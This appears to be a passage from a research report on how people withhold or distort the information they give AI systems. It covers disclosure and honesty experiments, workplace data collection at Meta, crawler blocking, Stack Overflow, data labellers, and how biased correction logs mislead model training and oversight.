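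*Partisan by proxy*, a 2026 preprint by the same researchers, is about people favouring their own group when they train AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) cites it.

The participants supplied every choice the researchers asked for, so none of this is withholding. But their choices no longer showed what they would ordinarily do, and a model trained on them would overestimate how often people turn down $3. That would mislead a company that wants to predict how customers respond to low offers. It might help a company that wants an AI to make fair offers, since people may have been showing the AI how they think people should behave.

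The claims examiner could do the same thing. Suppose the model drafts a payment of $2,000 on a claim that she thinks deserves a little more. Before the insurer told her about retraining, she might have approved it. Now she raises it to $2,200 because she doesn't want the model to learn to underpay people. Changes like this would add corrections to her log, but her silence about the drying equipment would keep others out, so a manager who only counted corrections might see no change.

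### Consent and reading the notice

All of these effects depend on people knowing that an AI will learn from them. Participants could hardly miss this in the experiments with videos and webcam pictures, but at work, people are more likely to find out from a notice that asks them to click a button.

*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) again used the ultimatum game, and let some participants choose whether their decisions would train an AI and whether to read about how it would use them. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Only those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

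Participants chose whether to read about the AI, so those who did may already have cared more about fairness and might have rejected more unfair offers anyway. The comparison between readers and non-readers is therefore weaker evidence than the earlier experiments, in which the researchers chose at random who would learn about the training.

In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues compared brief and detailed notices. People spent about as long reading each one and changed their behaviour by similar amounts, so employers probably can't inform workers better just by writing a longer notice.

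The 41% refusal rate in the video experiment therefore looks more like the response of workers who understand where their data goes than of workers whose employer has met a legal duty to tell them. A worker who clicks through a notice may go on sharing everything, but could become more reluctant if a colleague or a union later explains it, even though the company's policy hasn't changed.

Until then, the training data will mix records from examiners who have read the notice with records from those who haven't. Two examiners with the same experience and opinions could leave different records because only one of them read it. Treiman and colleagues want organisations to document these shifts and allow for them. An insurer would record when each examiner learned that her corrections train the model, and check whether they changed afterwards.

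## Experiments on what people tell a machine that judges or watches them

Suppose the examiner discovers she has paid the same claim twice. She could report it to her supervisor or to a chatbot the insurer set up to collect such errors. Experiments on choices like this give conflicting results. People sometimes tell a machine embarrassing things they would keep from a person, but they also lie more readily to machines than to people when they gain from lying.

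### Embarrassing facts

For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 people to talk with an animated interviewer about their lives and mental health. They told some participants that the interviewer was automated, and others that a person in another room was operating it and could see and hear them. Some sessions were automated and others had a hidden operator, regardless of what participants had been told.

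Participants who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged than those who thought a person was in control (16.5 against 18.6), and less effort to make a good impression. Whether a person or a computer was really in control made no difference. One participant who knew about the observers complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

The difference in fear was about 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the test statistics, although the paper gives 0.75. The feelings were also self-reported, and the researchers dropped more than a third of the sample, including everyone who didn't believe what they had been told. According to USC Today, a journal article on the research reports that people were also more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing. A 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, as summarised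 by Gratch and colleagues, found that people disclose more on computers than in traditional assessments, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised matters.

Admitting to symptoms can also damage a soldier's career. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, studied members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. The soldiers answered three questions about post-traumatic stress symptoms on an official form that went into their military records, on an anonymous form, and in a private conversation with a virtual interviewer. The 24 soldiers in the analysis reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous form and 0.79 to the interviewer.

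In a second study, 126 serving and former service members reported an average of 1.05 symptoms on the anonymous form and 1.21 to the interviewer, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The difference was much clearer among people with milder symptoms, who reported 0.17 on the form and 0.53 to the interviewer.

Neither study included a human interviewer, so they don't show that soldiers would tell a machine more than a person. Everyone also filled in the anonymous form before the interview, and the machine interviewer asked open-ended questions with follow-ups, which may have helped people remember more.

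### When people prefer to tell a person

Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, found that people were less willing to disclose to a chatbot than to a doctor. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor face to face, 4.23 with a doctor by text and 3.85 with a chatbot. People felt no less inhibited with the chatbot than with a doctor in either format.

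The difference between the chatbot and the doctor who texted could be due to chance. The comparison is also weak because many participants didn't seem convinced that the doctor was human. On a scale from 1 to 7, the doctor group's average agreement that they had chatted with a machine was 5.12, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92. The experiment also didn't require anyone to reveal a real secret.

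Comfort, as well as embarrassment, may affect how much people disclose. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as a person and found it more comforting, though most suspected it was a chatbot. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites one study in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot, and another in which people were less tense with a robot. These two findings could both be true, since someone can feel relaxed and still say little.

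People may also answer differently in later conversations than in their first. In an earlier experiment that the robot paper describes, people who talked to a robot ten times over five weeks disclosed more as time went on. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which people who kept talking to a virtual human gave increasingly flattering answers. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts*, a meta-analysis of 21 studies, draws on the theory that people treat computers as social beings. If they do, embarrassment could return as chatbots become more lifelike.

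### Lying when it pays

Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked 468 people to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss earned 2 Swiss francs, so an honest person could expect 10 francs and a liar could claim 20. The researchers couldn't prove that any particular person had lied, but they could estimate how much each group lied. If a group reports a share p of its tosses as wins, and nobody reports a win as a loss, the estimated share of losing tosses reported as wins is 2p − 1.

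| How people reported | Participants | Losing tosses reported as wins |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call with a person | 152 | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 86 | 11.8% |
| Call to a recorded voice | 69 | 20.2% |
| Online form | 161 | 23.4% |

People cheated about as much in writing as in speech, and a recorded human voice didn't reduce cheating. According to Cohn's summary for the University of Michigan School of Information, 9% cheated with a person and 22% with a bot. Those figures match the share of losing tosses that people reported as wins, so they don't show what share of people lied.

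About 21% of people who reported to a machine claimed eight or more wins, compared with 8% of those who reported to a person and the 5.5% expected by chance. In a second experiment, people chose between the call and the form. For each extra win they had claimed in an earlier round, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form.

This is consistent with the virtual interviewer results, although the two seem to conflict. Embarrassment discourages patients from admitting symptoms and coin-tossers from falsely claiming nine wins. If a machine reduces embarrassment, patients become more honest and coin-tossers become less honest.

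The machines in these experiments date from 2013 and 2014, and they couldn't question a suspicious answer. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) considers what happens when a machine can detect lies, and cites experiments in which people cheated less near a robot or avatar that seemed aware of what was going on than when they were alone. A modern chatbot that questions unlikely answers might therefore get more honest reports than an online form, though perhaps less honest ones than a person would get.

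### Being watched by an algorithm

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) had students think up ideas for a theme park over Zoom, first in groups and then alone. They told some students that a research assistant was monitoring them and others that an AI was. After three minutes, the monitor told every group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The "AI" was just a Zoom account the researchers had set up.

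Among 157 students, 31% of those with the AI monitor criticised the surveillance afterwards, compared with 7% of those with the human monitor. When working alone, students with the AI monitor came up with 6.1 ideas on average, and those with the human monitor came up with 8.4. Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people and made both monitors send the same written message. The gap in ideas narrowed to 6.2 against 7.7. This time, 12% of those with the AI monitor criticised the surveillance, and nobody with the human monitor did.

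Schlund and Zitek interpret the smaller number of ideas as resistance, which would make it a form of withholding. But the students may have produced fewer ideas because they were stressed. They felt less free when the AI monitored them, yet in the second experiment, how free they felt didn't predict how many ideas they produced.

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found the reverse in five experiments. People accepted tracking more willingly when only technology did it, because they worried less about being judged negatively. The purpose of the tracking may explain the disagreement. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that employees may accept tracking more readily when it feels like feedback rather than control.

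Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre that analysed some of their calls. Their intention to quit averaged 5.20 on a 7-point scale when an algorithm analysed the calls to evaluate them, and 4.34 when it did so only to help them improve. Replacing the algorithm with a human changed the average by less than 0.3 in either case, which could have been chance.

An insurer could therefore tell its examiners that it will use the correction log only for feedback. The examiners would have to believe this, though, and *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025) links perceived algorithmic surveillance to lower trust, based on three surveys of 435 European crowdworkers.

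### Performing for an AI assessor

People may also change their answers to suit what they think an AI will rate highly. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies, mostly about applying for jobs or college places, with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them.

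One of the studies included people who expected no assessment. They rated how analytically they approach tasks at 5.42 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. The AI group's ratings were therefore further than the human group's from those of people who expected no assessment.

In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight of their own qualities to qualify for a real research pool. They ranked their analytical qualities slightly higher when assessed by an algorithm than when assessed by a person. In a later version, this effect disappeared when people first wrote down why the algorithm might have the opposite strengths to those they expected. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

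Much of what an experienced examiner knows is intuition. If she thinks an AI values only analysis, she may write that an invoice exceeds the guideline price and leave out that the contractor's bills have looked wrong to her for years. Nobody has tested whether people do this when they explain real work, but if they do, their explanations would lack knowledge that the insurer can't find in a manual.

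### Hiding agreement with the AI

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how workers behave when a human evaluator can see how much they rely on AI. He hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to categorize 50 blurred images. After each choice, the worker saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from her answer. The AI was right 85% of the time, and no worker was more accurate without it.

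A human-resources specialist would score the workers, and some would be invited back at double the pay. The specialist would see how accurate each worker's final answers were and, for a random two-thirds of the workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task.

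Workers still switched less when the specialist could see it, on 26.2% of images instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They lost a net of about six correct answers for every ten recommendations they rejected because of the evaluator. Accuracy fell about as much when Almog simulated overriding, at random, some of the switches made by workers whose reliance was private, so the observed workers weren't singling out the AI's worse suggestions.

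Telling some workers that the specialist already knew they had strong records had no effect. Workers often explained that it raised expectations they then had to meet. Their fear of looking bad was reasonable, because when Almog paid returning workers to pick out accurate colleagues, they penalised a colleague slightly more for using the AI's advice three times than for giving one wrong answer. About 30% of the workers he asked wanted him to leave their AI use out of their public feedback.

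At the insurer, this kind of concern would add corrections to the log. An examiner who agrees with the model's draft might change it anyway to show that she can think for herself.

### Who sees the answer, and what it can cost

| Experiment | What honesty could cost | Who received the answer | More honest or open with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | Embarrassment | Researchers | A supposed machine |
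| Alsaad and colleagues | Embarrassment, loss of privacy | An imagined doctor or chatbot | A person, face to face |
| Maréchal and colleagues | Up to 20 francs | Researchers | A person |
| Goergen and colleagues | A place in a research pool | The assessor | A person, slightly |

Embarrassment seems to depend mainly on who is listening at the time. In the coin-tossing experiment, the researchers knew everyone's name and eventually received every report, but people still lied less when they had to report to a person directly. Gratch and colleagues cite a similar effect in surveys, where people answer more honestly if they seal their answers in an envelope, even though they know somebody will read them later.

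Fear of punishment depends more on who reads the answer afterwards. Lucas and colleagues cite a larger study in which soldiers who answered anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as appeared on the official forms. The anonymous group were volunteers, so they may have differed from the other soldiers. In their own small sample, Lucas and colleagues found no clear difference between anonymous and official answers.

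If the examiner reports her double payment to a chatbot that forwards the report to her manager, she would therefore avoid an awkward conversation but not a disciplinary hearing. If admitting the mistake would lose her a bonus, the chatbot might make the mistake easier to deny. It would also do little to help someone who is guarding her expertise, because knowing how to spot a padded bill isn't embarrassing. The professionals who shared less know-how with AI systems than with people were guarding expertise of this kind.

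Nobody appears to have tested the examiner's choice, in which an employee decides whether to admit a real mistake to an AI or a human supervisor, and the same manager can later use the answer against her. Admitting the mistake is both embarrassing and risky, so the existing experiments don't predict whether she would be more willing to admit it to a machine. Those experiments also asked people direct questions, whereas an examiner usually has to bring up a problem herself, as employees do when they decide whether to speak up to a human boss. In Almog's experiment the evaluator was a person, so it is unclear whether workers would also hide their reliance on AI from an AI evaluator.

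## Cases of refusal and concealment at work, on the web and in data labelling

Outside experiments, open refusal is the best documented, because petitions and websites that block AI crawlers leave public traces. Successful concealment leaves very few, so reports of it rely mostly on anonymous accounts. Evidence of harm to models is even scarcer, although researchers have measured what a model loses when its developers respect website owners' refusals.

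### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to collect training data for AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots. Meta told staff that its models still struggled with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

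Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which AI agents do most of the work while employees direct and review them. He wanted the agents to detect when an employee felt the need to step in, and to improve as a result. An insurer keeps a log of its examiners' corrections for the same reason.

Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop". That week, Meta also confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled.

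Meta said it would not use the recordings to assess anyone's performance. Employees who believed this no longer had to fear that the software would be used to judge their work, but they still had reason to fear being replaced, since Meta was openly building agents to do office work while cutting office jobs.

In early May, employees started a petition against the program, *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, demanding that Meta stop collecting this data from employees, contract workers and interns. They warned that the software would inevitably pick up social security numbers and health information, and complained that executives could opt out. Their arguments were about privacy, consent and security, not jobs. One engineer's post in support reached nearly 20,000 coworkers, according to WIRED's *An Engineer’s Post Protesting Laptop Surveillance Is Going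 Viral Inside Meta* (2026). The engineer called the recording an invasion of privacy and objected to a world in which companies exploit people for training data.

Signature counts range from more than 1,500 to nearly 2,000, partly because journalists reported them at different times. The highest count is about 2.5% of the roughly 80,000 people Meta employed before the layoffs, but Meta was recording only its US staff, so the share of affected employees who signed was probably higher. People signed with their names and job titles just before a round of layoffs, which may have discouraged others who agreed.

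Some other employees resisted quietly. WIRED's sources said that employees reluctant to sign were putting off installing the software despite constant reminders. heise's *After protests* reports that some repeatedly ignored the request for consent, while others disabled the program in their device settings.

This is the nearest thing to concealment in the Meta case, but nobody has said how many people did it. A company can also detect it by checking which laptops are sending no data. Obstruction with the recorder left on would be much harder to detect. Gans and Landry, who open their paper with the Meta case, suggest that a worker might leave out context when diagnosing a problem, or not label exceptions, but the reports from Meta don't describe anyone doing either.

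On June 2, Meta began letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*). Exemptions were available to people who regularly handled sensitive information, remote workers with limited bandwidth, and people who couldn't easily keep a laptop plugged in (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*).

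The last two groups reflect complaints unrelated to rivalry or privacy. Some employees said the software had used up a month's home data allowance within days, according to HR Grapevine (2026). An employee who disabled it for that reason would leave the same gap in the data as one guarding her expertise.

Later that month, a Meta engineer discovered that anyone inside the company could read data the program had collected. The exposed tables included private conversations and performance data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta paused the whole program on June 22. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the program was still suspended in September and that Meta indicated taking part would be optional if it returned.

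The Meta case meets the first two parts of the four-part test. Employees knew how to use their computers, which was the information Meta wanted, and the recorder gave them an occasion to supply it. Their motives are less clear. Business Standard reports that some feared the data would help build systems to replace them, while others worried about exposing passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. The second group might have objected just as strongly if the recordings had been for human trainers.

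There is no evidence on the fourth part, harm to the data. Meta has not said whether it trained a model on the recordings, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the missing recordings mattered. The largest loss of data came when Meta paused the program, and the immediate reason for the pause was a security failure. The protests may have made Meta act sooner, but they hadn't stopped the recording in the previous two months.

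The employees may also have had limited bargaining power, because almost every office worker can use a dropdown menu. WIRED notes that other companies have typically collected such recordings from volunteers, some of them paid. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that they were better examples because they were more intelligent on average than the contractors Meta could hire. If he is right, their refusal could have deprived Meta of better data; otherwise, Meta could have got much the same data elsewhere.

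### Skills made from colleagues in China

In China, the argument in spring 2026 was about written know-how. Anthropic had introduced "skills" for its Claude models in late 2025. A skill is a file of instructions and background information that tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task. Some employers began requiring staff to write skills for their own work, according to The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026).

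An open-source project called colleague.skill turned this into a national joke. Users upload a coworker's emails, chat messages and documents, and the program produces a skill meant to imitate that person. Its developer, Zhou Tianyi, is a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that Zhou told a Chinese news outlet he had built it on a whim in under four hours. Zhou described it as a tool for when a colleague quits and leaves behind a pile of unmaintained documents.

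The project received more than 6,600 stars in five days on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users star projects to bookmark them, and they star jokes as well as useful software. More than a dozen spin-offs followed, including ex.skill for former partners and boss.skill for managers. One popular line was "My skill has been uploaded, and my desk has been cleared." This is good evidence that office workers were anxious, but it doesn't show how many companies replaced anyone with a skill or whether the skills worked. Developers who built imitations of a well-known education consultant from his public interviews and writings put the imitations' accuracy at only 50% to 60%.

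Reports from that spring describe some workers leaving useful details out of the files their employers wanted. Developers released tools that rewrite a work document so that it still looks complete but contains little an agent could use. If the claims examiner handed in a file like this, it would include the instruction to "check the invoice carefully" but omit the rule about drying equipment. This would be evasive hiding, and her manager would have no reason to ask again.

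But these tools are weak evidence that workers conceal their knowledge. Some people share them as satire, as they did colleague.skill, and someone who downloads one may never use it at work. No public study seems to have checked what a worker left out of her file, or compared an agent using that file with one using a full version.

A file with little in it protects a worker less than it appears to if the employer also has years of her messages. Colleague.skill uses what the worker has already written to other people, so it doesn't need her cooperation. To keep her rule from such a program, the examiner would have to avoid mentioning it in emails and chats from the start.

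Chen Tianhao, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, argues that workers should in principle own the know-how they develop on the job, and that future employment contracts should define how employers can use it. In the economic models, similar individual ownership gave little protection to workers whose colleagues knew the same things.

### Websites that block AI crawlers

AI companies collect text from the web with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, or can forbid copying in the site's terms of service. Both are refusals that anyone can look up.

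*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains. It found that within about a year, owners had used robots.txt to close off at least 5% of the text in C4, a large public collection of web pages that many developers have used for training. Among the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, the figure was at least 28%. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

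Developers who respected these requests would lose 28% of the best-kept pages, compared with 5% of the web in general. They could replace the lost text with text from other sites, but it would probably be worse.

Blocking has since become easier. In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites and testing a system that let site owners charge for access. It said more than a million customers had already chosen to block AI crawlers. Cloudflare sells these services, but a count of its customers' settings is better evidence than a poll of people's intentions.

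A request in robots.txt doesn't stop a crawler whose operator ignores it. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around blocks, an accusation Perplexity disputed. Figures for restricted text therefore show how many owners refused, not how much text AI companies went without.

Website owners' motives also differ from those of a worker guarding her job. Many want payment. Reddit, for example, agreed in 2024 to license its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year. Others object to the cost of serving crawlers, or fear that people will read a chatbot's summary and never visit the site. Owners with that last fear do see AI as a rival, but they often didn't write the pages themselves. Reddit's users did not set the price of their posts, and a journalist may have no say in whether her newspaper blocks crawlers.

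Unlike the workplace cases, the web case includes a measurement of the effect on a model. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues trained fairly small language models (1.5 billion parameters) on web text with and without sites whose owners had opted out. As of January 2025, leaving those sites out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but excluding major publishers lowered performance in specialised areas such as biomedical research.

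This makes sense if many sites repeat general knowledge while a few publishers hold most of the specialised material. The results may not apply to today's much larger models, which could pick up rarer facts from the excluded pages. The experiment also removed whole sites openly, so it doesn't show what happens when individuals secretly leave things out of data that looks complete.

### Protest and decline at Stack Overflow

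Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In May 2024, it announced a deal to supply its content to OpenAI. Some users tried to delete their best answers in protest, or replaced them with complaints. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some of the users.

These users clearly had the knowledge, and their timing and messages make their motive unusually plain. They objected to a particular company using their answers in a particular way. But they had already shared the information, and trying to withdraw it probably achieved very little. Stack Overflow kept earlier versions of the answers, and other people had long been able to download copies under a licence that users can't revoke. The protest could only have kept information out of a model's training data if the users also stopped answering new questions.

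Posting on Stack Overflow fell sharply, but much of the fall came before the protest. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity fell by about 25% in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a period that ended a year before the OpenAI deal. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time.

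The most likely explanation is that programmers asked a chatbot instead of other people. A programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT never posts the question, so an expert who would gladly have answered it never sees it. Neither of them is withholding anything. New posts received similar votes to earlier ones, which suggests that the site wasn't losing only its worst questions.

The loss could still affect training because future models will have fewer public discussions of new programming tools to learn from. The company that runs the chatbot may keep the private conversations that replaced them. An AI developer who blamed the shortage on protest might offer users credit or payment to return, but this would do little good if they had simply stopped needing the site.

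### Paid labellers and expert contractors

Data labellers are paid to write examples for AI systems, choose between answers or mark mistakes. They seem to have a strong reason to withhold what they know, because many can see they are training a system to do their own work.

*Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, a September 2025 story in WIRED, reports that the contractor GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who had evaluated and improved Google's AI products. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system that would rate answers automatically. The story describes disputes over pay and conditions, but it doesn't report that raters gave worse ratings to protect their jobs.

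If they had, it would be hard to tell from the ratings alone, because labellers often work in a hurry, which makes them miss more errors whether or not they fear being replaced. One rater told the Guardian in 2025 that her time limit for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15.

There is much better evidence that labellers use AI to write their answers. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical research. They estimated from the text and keystroke records that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a later study of a similar task, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% did so. That share fell by about half when they asked workers not to use AI and made it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste.

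That response suggests that most of these workers were saving time. A worker who wanted to keep her skills from an AI could still type a vague summary after the researchers disabled pasting. Many of the AI-written summaries were good, though more alike than the human ones, so a company could pay for them as high-quality human labels without noticing that a model had written them.

Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) registered a plan for a larger experiment, now under way, in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*. They plan to give about 3,000 people on Prolific, and additional participants from other websites, a set of paid tasks that includes data labelling. They will randomly vary the basic pay, the bonus for good work, the tools that discourage AI use, and the penalties for it. Some poor data may come from bots or careless people attracted by the pay, and some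 from capable people who let a chatbot do the work, and the experiment should help to separate the two.

The planned study won't show whether people hold back because they see AI as a rival, since it doesn't vary what participants believe their answers are for. A researcher could test this by telling half the labellers that their work would train an automatic labeller and the other half that it would check a finished product. If, with the same pay and time limits, the first group made more mistakes on difficult items they had previously got right, that would be good evidence of withholding.

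Expert contractors, such as lawyers or doctors hired to write and grade model answers, may have less reason than the examiner to protect their knowledge, even though it is more valuable. The insurer that buys the examiner's knowledge also employs her and might replace her. A lawyer who grades contracts for an AI company usually earns her living elsewhere, and the company can hire another lawyer if she declines. Holding back would cost her the fee and barely change the prospects of lawyers in general. Reviewers may also reject poor work, so she has a direct reason to do it well.

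Sarah O'Connor's Financial Times column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), republished in The Straits Times, describes two firms that obtained such knowledge from their own experts. Ford rehired veteran engineers to help improve its automated quality systems. The investment firm Bridgewater wanted AI to pick out relevant information from news stories and financial documents. Leading general models were right only about half the time, even with better prompts. A smaller model that Bridgewater trained with its experts' help was right about 85% of the time.

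O'Connor concludes that workers with knowledge like this will have more leverage than they expect. The Bridgewater result gives a rough idea of what a firm could lose if all its experts refused, but not of what one reluctant expert could do. Both firms' experts evidently cooperated. A firm whose experts quietly held back might conclude that the task was too hard for AI.

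## What missing human information does to training and oversight

Losing a tenth of examiners' corrections does little harm to an insurance claims model if the missing corrections resemble the rest. The harm is much greater if examiners enter routine corrections but withhold those that took twenty years to learn, because the insurer then misjudges where the model fails. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in a real company, so the best evidence comes from worked examples, theorems, and surveys whose answers researchers could check against official records.

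### Why the cause of a gap matters

Statisticians classify missing data by what causes the gaps, as *Accounting for bias due to outcome data missing not at random* explains. Data are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the data, as when a server fault deletes every tenth correction. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on things the analyst can see. For example, if the night shift enters half as many of its corrections as the day shift, and the log records the shift, the analyst can count each night-shift correction twice to compensate.

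Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. An examiner who skips the drying-equipment correction because of what it would reveal creates this kind of gap.

The standard methods for handling missing data don't work well here. Multiple imputation fills each gap with plausible values learned from the complete records, and inverse probability weighting gives extra weight to records that resemble the missing ones. By default, both methods assume that data are missing at random, and they can give biased results when that assumption is false. An insurer that filled the gaps in its log this way would mostly add more routine corrections, because those are the ones already in the log.

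### The hardest claims look safest

Suppose the model drafts decisions on 1,000 claims, 150 of which need expert knowledge such as the drying-equipment rule. The examiners correct most ordinary errors but only a fifth of the errors that take expertise to spot.

| | Expert claims | Other claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Errors by the model | 30 | 70 | 100 |
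| True error rate | 20% | 8.2% | 10% |
| Errors the examiners correct | 6 | 63 | 69 |
| Error rate in the log | 4% | 7.4% | 6.9% |

The overall error rate in the log is too low but still plausible. The bigger problem is that the log makes expert claims look safer than the others, when the model is more than twice as likely to get them wrong. A manager who wants to save on review will probably stop reviewing the claims with the fewest corrections, which are the ones that most need review.

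The damage from this depends on what the examiners did with the 24 errors they left out of the log. If they approved the bad drafts, the insurer was already making 24 wrong decisions on expert claims, and without review it makes 30. If they settled those claims by telephone instead, the number rises from zero to 30. The insurer can't tell from the log which happened, because it contains the same six corrections in both cases.

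Approving the bad drafts also harms the next version of the model, because when the company retrains on the log, it treats the 24 uncorrected drafts as good examples. Examiners approved four errors for every one they corrected on the expert claims, compared with one for every nine they corrected on the other claims. Retraining could therefore improve the model on ordinary claims while reinforcing its mistakes on expert ones.

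The order reverses only if the examiners leave out at least 19 of the 30 expert errors. With less withholding, expert claims would still look riskier than the rest, but by less than they should. The example also assumes that examiners never change a correct draft, which may not hold, since Almog's freelancers overrode good advice to look independent. Finally, the same table would result if the examiners had failed to notice the 24 errors. The manager would make the same bad decision, but the remedy would be to train the examiners rather than build their trust.

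### Why a bigger log doesn't help

If the insurer waits until it has 100 times as many claims, the log will contain 600 corrections on 15,000 expert claims, which is still 4%. The usual margin of error shrinks from about 3 percentage points to about 0.3, so the manager becomes more confident in a number that is 16 points too low.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys about COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. One survey, run through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week, but in May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A survey of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, came much closer. Its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

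Bradley and colleagues explain the difference with a formula from earlier work on big data:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

- N is the size of the population and n is the number of people or cases on record.
- σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the cases vary.
- ρ is the correlation between a case's value and whether it is on record. In a random sample it is close to zero.

In the example of the 150 expert claims, suppose the examiners leave the 24 awkward drafts blank instead of approving them. The insurer then has verdicts on 126 claims, including six errors, for an error rate of 4.8%. Here ρ is −0.87, the square root is 0.44 and σ is 0.4. Their product is −0.15, which is the gap between 4.8% and the true rate of 20%. With 100 times as many claims, N and n both grow a hundredfold, so the right-hand side stays the same.

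The formula also shows that a biased dataset may be no more accurate than a much smaller random sample. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's weekly estimate in April 2021 was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. By the same measure, the insurer's 126 verdicts are about as informative as seven randomly chosen, properly checked expert claims. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies the formula to machine learning, where engineers often assume that adding data can only help.

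Blanks are much less harmful than false approvals. With 24 blanks, the manager knows that the error rate on expert claims is between 4%, if all 24 drafts were fine, and 20%, if none were. If the examiners instead approve the bad drafts, any of the 144 approvals could be wrong, and the manager can tell from the log alone only that the rate is between 4% and 100%.

A biased log can still be useful for some purposes. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found an even worse result in India, where about 25,000 responses a week were only as accurate as a random sample of two people. But it also found that such surveys were better at estimating differences, such as the change in vaccination over time, because some of the bias cancels out. Similarly, if examiners always correct a fifth of the expert errors, corrections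 would still double, from 6 to 12, when the errors double. The trend becomes misleading when the rate of withholding changes, for instance after the company announces redundancies. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the vaccination study, argues more generally that no single number can show whether a survey is fit for every purpose.

### When silence makes a system look worse

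Missing feedback can also make a model look worse than it is. Chatbot users tend to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down when an answer delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite one system whose users rated 34% of answers as good when the estimated true figure was 83%. The figures come from their own earlier filing, so they serve better as an illustration than as a typical case.

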